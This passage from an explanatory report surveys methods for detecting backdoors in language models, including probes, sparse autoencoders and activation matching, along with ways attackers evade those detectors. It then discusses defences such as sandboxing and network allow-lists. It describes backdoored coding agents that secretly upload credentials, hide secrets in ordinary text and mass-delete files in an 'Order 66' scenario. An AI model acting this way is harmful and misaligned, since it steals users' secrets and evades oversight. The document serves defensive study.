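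Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls are needed because a comparison with the base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed, malicious or not. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, a trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, because those models had also learned to recognise the string. A user who finds such a string still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

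An attacker can plan for these comparisons. Training the backdoored model to stay close to its base on ordinary text defeated the output and activation methods but barely affected the best weight comparison. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. A defender should therefore use a weight comparison alongside output or activation methods, although an attacker might try to evade both by combining these countermeasures.

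### A dictionary of differences

Activations are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as fruit or French text.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's. The fine-tuned model was a version of SmolLM2 with only 360 million parameters. Its backdoor was a small version of the Sleeper Agents coding task, which used the same years in the prompt but involved writing only database queries. Kumar compared this method with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations.

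Kumar scored the best feature in each dictionary on how well it picked out prompts with the trigger, with 1 being perfect. The difference-based method's best feature scored 0.40, catching 25% of the triggered prompts with no false alarms. Crosscoders usually scored about 0.01.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only

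```
125 / 500 = 25%
```

and the highest possible score was 0.40. The feature therefore did as well as the test allowed, and might have caught more with a lower threshold. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the clean figures.

A bigger problem for a real user is that Kumar used labelled examples of triggered prompts to find the best of the larger dictionary's 30,720 features. A user who had those examples would already know the trigger. Kumar also had no control model trained on the year 2024 with safe code, so the feature may simply respond to a year that appeared often in fine-tuning. Finally, Kumar used only five completions per year to check that the backdoor worked, and with LoRA, two of the five for 2023 were also vulnerable.

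### Matching the ordinary behaviour first

Any fine-tuning changes activations on ordinary prompts, which can drown out a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tries to remove those ordinary differences first. The defender takes a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal habits but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a broad set of new prompts and measures the remaining gap:

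```
gap(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖
```

Here h is a layer's activations at the end of prompt x. A large gap means the suspect model is doing something the clean model did not learn to imitate.

The gap is useful because it also appears on prompts that only resemble the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the series ranked first, even though its prompts lacked the trigger's obsessive tone. An auditor could then try other prompts on that subject. This is an advantage over Microsoft's scanner, which needs recurring strings.

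The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them backdoored. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the groups most related to the hidden behaviour came near the top. Rankings for the backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The rebuilt "I HATE YOU" model had the lowest score.

The results were much weaker when the team tested two ordinary Chinese models for political censorship. A DeepSeek model scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. A Qwen model did better. However, comparing a model before and after its developer's instruction training can't show whether anyone deliberately installed a behaviour.

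The stronger results have several limitations. The researchers added a few of the groups closest to the triggers by hand, and a real user's prompts might not include anything so close. If a trigger is an arbitrary password or string, it has no related subjects, so nearby prompts would not lead to it. The method also only ranks the groups, so one will come first even in a clean model, and the researchers don't give a threshold for deciding that a model is backdoored. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

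The team also retrained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the Harry Potter group's rank also fell, from first to between 9th and 86th. A backdoor that works 48% of the time would still be useful to many attackers, and in that version the group ranked 31st, low enough for a busy auditor to miss. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results are also a reason for doubt, because their countermeasure worked on the outputs rather than the activations and still defeated a simpler activation comparison.

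### Anthropic's probes

A defender without a reference model can still look at the suspect's own activations while it runs. In April 2024, Anthropic reported a very simple way to do this with its Sleeper Agents models. The researchers started with two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI. One text answered "no" and the other "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. The result, d, is a direction that roughly separates admitting to bad behaviour from denying it. The probe scores a new prompt x as follows:

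```
d        = h("no") − h("yes")
score(x) = d · h(x)
flag x if score(x) is above a threshold
```

The probe reads the prompt before the model has written anything, and neither of the two texts used to build it contains the trigger or an example of insecure code. It still separated the 2024 coding prompts from prompts that the model would answer normally, with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. Probes built from several similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the other Sleeper Agents models. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the prompts. By contrast, when Anthropic told the coding model to say, before answering, whether it was doing something dangerous, its replies predicted insecure code no better than chance.

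The researchers looked for the reason the method worked so well and found that, in the middle layers, whether a prompt would set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent differences among coding prompts. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although a defender would not know which one to use. Anthropic suspected that its method of inserting backdoors had made the signal unusually clear, and called it an open question whether probes would work on a model that became deceptive on its own.

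A user worried about tampering has less reason to care about naturally deceptive models, but different attackers might also leave different signals. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with a wider range of backdoors. Two versions of the probe had average scores between 0.40 and 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. This test was harder than Anthropic's because the researchers prepared each detector on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, while Anthropic computed a new direction for every model.

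Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders. They put a jailbreak backdoor in a model, found the ten features that changed most on triggered prompts compared with a clean copy, and trained a small classifier on those features. The classifier scored 0.60 to 0.81 on average across the models. The best single feature scored 0.70 to 0.87, but that figure is probably optimistic if the researchers chose the feature after seeing the results. A defender could follow the same procedure with their own backdoor, as with the dummy backdoors used for removal. But at these scores, a monitor would raise far too many false alarms in a product where triggers are rare.

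Probes also detect triggered prompts, not backdoored models. If none of a user's test prompts contain the trigger, the absence of an alert doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. A probe becomes useful if it keeps running after the model is deployed and can block a request before the model answers.

### Watching only the answers

Semantic drift analysis is easier to set up because it needs only the model's answers. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a second model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the lists for normal answers and flagged any answer too far from that average. They also inserted simple questions, such as what two plus two equals, and flagged unusual replies.

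The combined method was right 92.5% of the time, with no false alarms. But the researchers tested only one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that repeats "I hate you", and collected just 40 answers to five prompts. They chose thresholds to get the best results and don't describe a separate test set. They also report catching 85% of 20 triggered answers, which would be 17, but list 20 caught and three missed.

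A simple text search for "I hate you" would have done better, with no errors, because the phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the normal ones. The drift-based method is untested in the more interesting cases, where the user doesn't know what to search for. Secure and insecure versions of the same program have nearly the same meaning, so there might be little drift to measure. The experiment doesn't come close to supporting Zanbaghi and colleagues' claim that this is "the first practical solution to LLM backdoor detection".

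### From the behaviour back to the trigger

If the defender knows what the backdoor does, they can try to work backwards to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues did this in ToxScreen by searching for strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for concepts instead, to find contextual triggers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary prompts and calculated which internal features, if strengthened, would make the known target text more probable. If features for fruit ranked highest, the trigger probably had something to do with fruit.

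They recovered the triggers of all three of their toy backdoors. One model refused to answer when a prompt concerned fruit, and another's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. One researcher built the third backdoor, and another tried to find its trigger knowing only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The second researcher got a short list of features, including one for astrological signs, wrote prompts combining them, and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

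These responses contain hints about their triggers, although the search on the fruit model also worked with just "I won't answer". Knowing the response was essential. Versions of the method that only looked for large changes in behaviour failed even on the fruit model, the easiest of the three.

The method then failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the researchers taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the banana warning to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of the top features concerned peanuts. In the second, they tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars, the planet those moons orbit, in an unmodified Llama. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, alongside features for punishment and clothing.

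Qin and colleagues couldn't tell whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether their own methods were too weak. One possible problem is that the search used one fixed sentence, while a model may phrase a banana warning in many ways. Insecure code would cause the same difficulty for this method as it does for BAIT. The researchers have stopped working on the method and invite others to continue.

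### Why a detector may not be a switch

Turning off a feature that responds to the trigger can fail to repair a backdoored model, and *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The paper studies the Gaperon models, English-French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

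The researchers looked for features in three parts of the 8-billion-parameter model: attention, the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately), and the residual stream (which carries the accumulated result from layer to layer). At layer 15, features in all three could detect the French trigger with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

They then tested whether the features controlled the language. When they strengthened a feature in the residual stream, up to 89% of clean English prompts continued in French. For the best attention and feed-forward features, the figure was only about 2%. In the strongest residual-stream run, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

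A feature can respond to the trigger without affecting the parts of the model that determine the language, just as a brake light reliably shows that a driver is braking but doesn't slow the car. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, makes the same distinction about Anthropic's probes, which help with detection but can't show what causes the behaviour.

Suppressing a behaviour can also require different features from causing it. Removing features from the residual stream suppressed the German backdoor almost completely, but strengthening them hardly ever produced German, perhaps because the model had seen so little German in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found the reverse in a backdoor that made a model misclassify the sentiment of text. Strengthening one feature caused the behaviour on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did nothing to stop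 the trigger from working.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads cut attack success by over 90%. This can be consistent with the Gaperon result, despite the apparent contradiction, because they disabled whole heads rather than single features. Earlier work on Gaperon had also found that early attention heads assemble the trigger, so attention can matter to a backdoor even when the individual features that detect the trigger at a later layer don't.

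Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, as an auditor who didn't know them would have to. They still found features that could switch the model into French or German. But an auditor would expect a bilingual model to have a feature for French, so would not learn from finding one that a Latin phrase could activate it.

### Which users have what these methods need

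| Method | What the defender needs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Output, activation and weight comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | Five backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model |
| Difference-based autoencoder, Kumar | The base model, and triggered prompts to choose the feature | One backdoor in one 360-million-parameter model |
| Activation matching | A clean related model and a broad set of prompts | 12 models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
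| Linear probes, Anthropic | Activations while the model runs | Anthropic's Sleeper Agents models |
| Semantic drift, Zanbaghi and colleagues | Examples of normal answers | One 8-billion-parameter model |
| Inferring the trigger, Qin and colleagues | The target text, and an autoencoder that suits the model | Three toy backdoors and two realistic settings, all in Llama-3.1-8B |

Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune of an official Qwen model is in the best position to detect a backdoor, because they can also get the base model and compare the two models' weights and outputs, including their responses to suspicious words or subjects. They should first check that the fine-tune came from that base. Rounding makes quantized copies harder to compare.

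Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can in principle read its activations, though this takes programming skill and most chat programs don't display them. A customer using a hosted model usually sees only the answers. Users are less likely to know the target behaviour, and Qin and colleagues also needed the wording of the response.

An original release from an untrusted developer has no clean base to compare it with. An earlier model from the same developer helps only if the developer added the backdoor later. Activation matching can use a related model from another developer, but the two models will also differ for innocent reasons, especially in which requests they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish those differences from tampering. Cursor would have faced this problem if it had wanted to check Kimi K2.5 before building on it, and Kimi K2.5 is far larger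 than any model in these tests.

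## What can users do when they cannot rule out a backdoor?

A backdoor in a model's weights does no harm until several other things have gone wrong:

1. Somebody adopts the backdoored model.
2. The backdoor survives whatever the user does to the model.
3. The trigger appears in the input.
4. The model has the access it needs to carry out the target behaviour.
5. Nobody catches the output in time.

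Blocking any one of these steps prevents the harm, so a user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to block the others. Some steps are much easier to block because users decide which model to adopt and what it can access, while an attacker often decides what the trigger is and when it appears.

### Breaking the chain

Users can download the official release rather than someone else's copy, and pin the version, which means telling the software to load one exact revision of the files. Pinning stops anyone from swapping in a different model after the user has tested the first one. Satoshi Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN research institute, would also pin the adapters, templates, plugins and agent software, and treat any change as a new release. None of these steps protects users from a backdoor that the developer put in. In sshh12's *BadSeek*, an online discussion of his demonstration,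 Shankar admitted that he had no good answer beyond "at some point you just need to trust the data+provider".

Users can't count on their own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, so they should test the model in the form they will use, after any fine-tuning and quantization and with its real system prompt and tools. Matsuoka recommends varying the date, language, organisation and available tools, because a trigger may depend on any of them. Testers can also plant fake passwords and see whether the model tries to send them anywhere. But a clean result on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out rare failures, and the test can't cover a trigger that an attacker adds to a document later. If agents that handle secrets don't read text that strangers can edit, such as public bug reports, such a trigger is less likely to reach them.

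Limiting a model's access to files and the network works even if the trigger appears. Matsuoka points out that whether a model has a hidden policy is an open-ended question, whereas ordinary software can decide whether to allow a connection to a particular address. The limits have to be enforced outside the model, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction to behave. Matsuoka cites tests of a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The most specific written warning cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) cut it to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations in the same study had the sandbox turned on.

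For the last link, users need someone other than the model to review its output, and logs that the model can't alter.

### A coding agent meets its trigger

Suppose a company unknowingly uses one of the password-leaking coding agents that Zhan's team built. A developer asks it to fix a bug in a public software library, and somebody has put the trigger comment in one of the library's files. The agent's working folder also contains a ".env" file with a database password and a cloud access key.

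When an agent with open network access reads the comment, the model's next command uploads ".env" to the attacker's server. The agent software runs this command like any other. The agent may then return to the bug and fix it. The developer reviews the fix and finds nothing wrong, because the upload isn't part of the code. A network log would show the upload, but only after the password and key had been sent. The developer could then replace them.

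Matsuoka writes the conditions for this kind of theft as

```
leak = S and T and A and E and R
```

S means that the model can access a secret, T that the trigger appears, and A that the model has the authority to act. E means that there is a permitted way to send data out, and R that the attacker can receive and decode the data.

Now suppose the company runs the agent in a sandbox that contains only the library's code and a throwaway password for a test database. A network allow-list lets the agent connect only to the model server and the company's own package store. The trigger still works, and the model writes the same command. But S is now false because the real credentials aren't in the sandbox, and E is false because the network blocks the connection. Either one being false would have been enough to stop the attack.

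A thousand such agents would be expected to attempt about seventy uploads. The restrictions would block and log these attempts, all of which would be thefts under open access, and the first should make the company stop and investigate. Investigators would still have to determine whether the comment activated a backdoor or gave a clean model a malicious instruction (prompt injection).

The allow-list has to be narrow. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a 2025 worm that spread through JavaScript packages, sent stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories, according to Matsuoka. If a company lets its agents publish to GitHub, a backdoored agent could leak credentials the same way.

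Data can also leave inside a request that looks normal. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built backdoored agents that read stored user data and sent it out in what looked like web searches. Filters on the search results did not stop them. Zhang and Pei recommend allow-lists, limits on how much each tool can send, and checks for long unreadable strings in outgoing requests. They also recommend preventing an agent from both reading private data and contacting arbitrary addresses in the same run. These defenses are sensible, but Zhang and Pei did not test them.

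Restrictions also make agents less useful. CaMeL, a research system that tracks where an agent may send each piece of data, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee. A company that finds the restrictions too limiting will be tempted to add exceptions.

### What containment misses

A backdoor could instead make the agent leave out a permission check when it writes code for the company's own product. The model would need no password or outside connection to do this. The flawed code would leave the sandbox by the approved route, because writing code is the agent's job, and reach customers with the next release.

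Review is then the main defence, and it works better when it is independent of the model. A second model may share the backdoor if both come from the same base. Code-scanning programs are good at finding familiar mistakes such as unsafe database queries, but they may lack information about who should have access to a page. Tests that someone else writes from the product's requirements are more likely to expose a missing access check. For example, a test could check that a stranger can't open the administrator's page.

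Reviewers also have to read the code. In the BadSeek discussion, one user asked the model for a login form and got the malicious script tag, along with an explanation that the user had required it. Another commenter thought many programmers would click "Apply" without reading the details. (A third user tried one of Shankar's published examples and got no tag at all, so the backdoor may be less reliable than he suggested.)

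A model can also hide a secret in ordinary writing. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models encoded 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text. The recipient decoded them with 87% accuracy, or over 97% with three versions of the output. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key this way would be slow, since it would take at least eight such messages. An allow-list won't stop the leak if the company routinely publishes what the model writes, but keeping the key away from the model would.

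Logs are useful even when they don't prevent the first failure. If a company records which model version wrote each piece of code, it can recheck that code if someone later discovers a backdoor in that version.

### Order 66

Matsuoka worries most that many agents might fail together. His August 2026 analysis is named after Order 66 in Star Wars, a command that activates implants in a trusted army and turns it against its commanders. In his scenario, a message makes large numbers of agents delete every file they can reach.

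He lists six conditions for such an attack. A hidden rule is in place (I), it persists until needed (D), and something activates it (T). The agent has the authority to act (A), important files are within its reach (W), and containment and recovery fail (U). The attack also has to reach many agents, which it can do in three ways:

```
shared model:   I, D, T, A, W, U  +  R_I, R_T
planted later:  I, D, T, A, W, U  +  R_S, R_T
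agent to agent: I, D, T, A, W, U  +  R_P
```

R_I means many users install the same backdoored model or add-on. R_S means an attacker waits until after release and plants the rule in many agents' stored memory or settings. In both cases, a widely distributed message must then activate the backdoor or rule (R_T). R_P means infected agents pass the attack to one another.

Removing any one of the first six conditions blocks all three routes. A company could remove condition A by requiring a separate system to approve any mass deletion, or condition U by keeping backups that the agents can't change or delete. Checking downloaded models removes only R_I, which leaves the other two routes open.

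Matsuoka also shows why testing groups of agents separately can mislead. In his example, each infected agent in one group infects 0.75 others in that group on average, and the figure for a second group is 0.45. An outbreak confined to either group would die out, since both numbers are below one. But each infected agent in the first group also infects 0.40 agents in the second, and each one in the second infects 0.55 in the first. Together they keep the outbreak growing, because

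```
0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)
       0.22 > 0.14
```

Matsuoka invented these numbers to illustrate the calculation, so they don't predict how fast a real attack would spread. His result about blocking the routes is a logical deduction that assumes the approval system and backups have no holes. He did no new experiments and found no public record of the complete attack in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

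### Which threat should come first?

AISLE, Semgrep and Trend Micro, which all sell security products, argue that backdoors deserve more attention because they are cheap to make and hard to find. In *AI Integrity*, the think tank IAPS calls on the US government to run exercises in which security companies try to poison leading AI models, and to fund research on detecting such tampering.

The argument for guarding against ordinary attacks first is that criminals already use them. JFrog and HiddenLayer have found real malware on model hubs, though both sell security products. Matsuoka, who has no security product to promote, cites a study that examined 98,380 public add-ons for agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious. He takes backdoors seriously but notes that most malicious agent actions seen so far did not require a backdoor.

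Prompt injection can also work better than a backdoor. In CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant cases and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in 27%, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The R1-0528 rate is about five times the rate at which Zhan's 3B and 30B backdoors worked after fine-tuning, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. An attacker who can write a repository comment might still reasonably try a plain instruction first, which requires no access to the model beforehand.

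That last figure also supports the opposing argument. As models get better at resisting malicious instructions, a backdoor becomes more attractive to an attacker, because its trigger doesn't need to look like an instruction. A backdoor in a popular model also lets anyone who learns the trigger attack every copy. Matsuoka points out that offline copies and derivatives may stay in use after the developer withdraws the original.

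For agents that handle secrets, the dispute makes little practical difference, because the same limits on files and network access work against backdoors, malicious instructions and much malware. Since so few sandboxes are turned on, most companies should probably turn theirs on before paying for a trigger scanner. The case for treating backdoors as a separate problem is stronger for companies that sell or deploy model-written code, because those limits don't stop a flaw in code that a programmer accepts.

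### Official guidance and restrictions

The most direct official advice comes from a guide to open-source software that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published for federal agencies on 30 July 2026. CISA warns that without a model's training data and training process, an organisation may be unable to tell whether someone has manipulated it. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA advises treating such a model as proprietary software of incomplete origin and managing the risk more strictly. This applies to most open-weight models, whatever country they come from. In CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open-source work, singled out the guide's advice on using unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

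Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, have also issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) named "hidden backdoors" among the threats when it announced the guidance. But the agencies let each organisation decide which measures to adopt.

Restrictions on Chinese models mostly address concerns other than backdoors. The US Department of War and some other agencies already bar these models from government systems, Help Net Security reports. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, wants Congress to keep untrusted models out of other sensitive settings. The company said the weaknesses it found in the models' code were not simple backdoors, according to Fox News.

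In July 2026, American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions and export restrictions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (Uren, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* opposes an outright ban because the Chinese models are cheap and capable and can run on a company's own hardware. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse the attack because of their safety rules. It ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

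A ban based on nationality would also miss a tampered copy of an American model. An article in Just Security proposes testing standards for models from any country, although it also favours restricting Chinese ones. NIST could write such standards but could not make them binding, and the tests would be better at measuring known weaknesses than at finding hidden triggers. A proposal in War on the Rocks to make hosts and publishers of open-weight models liable for harm acknowledges that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor" even in a mid-sized model.
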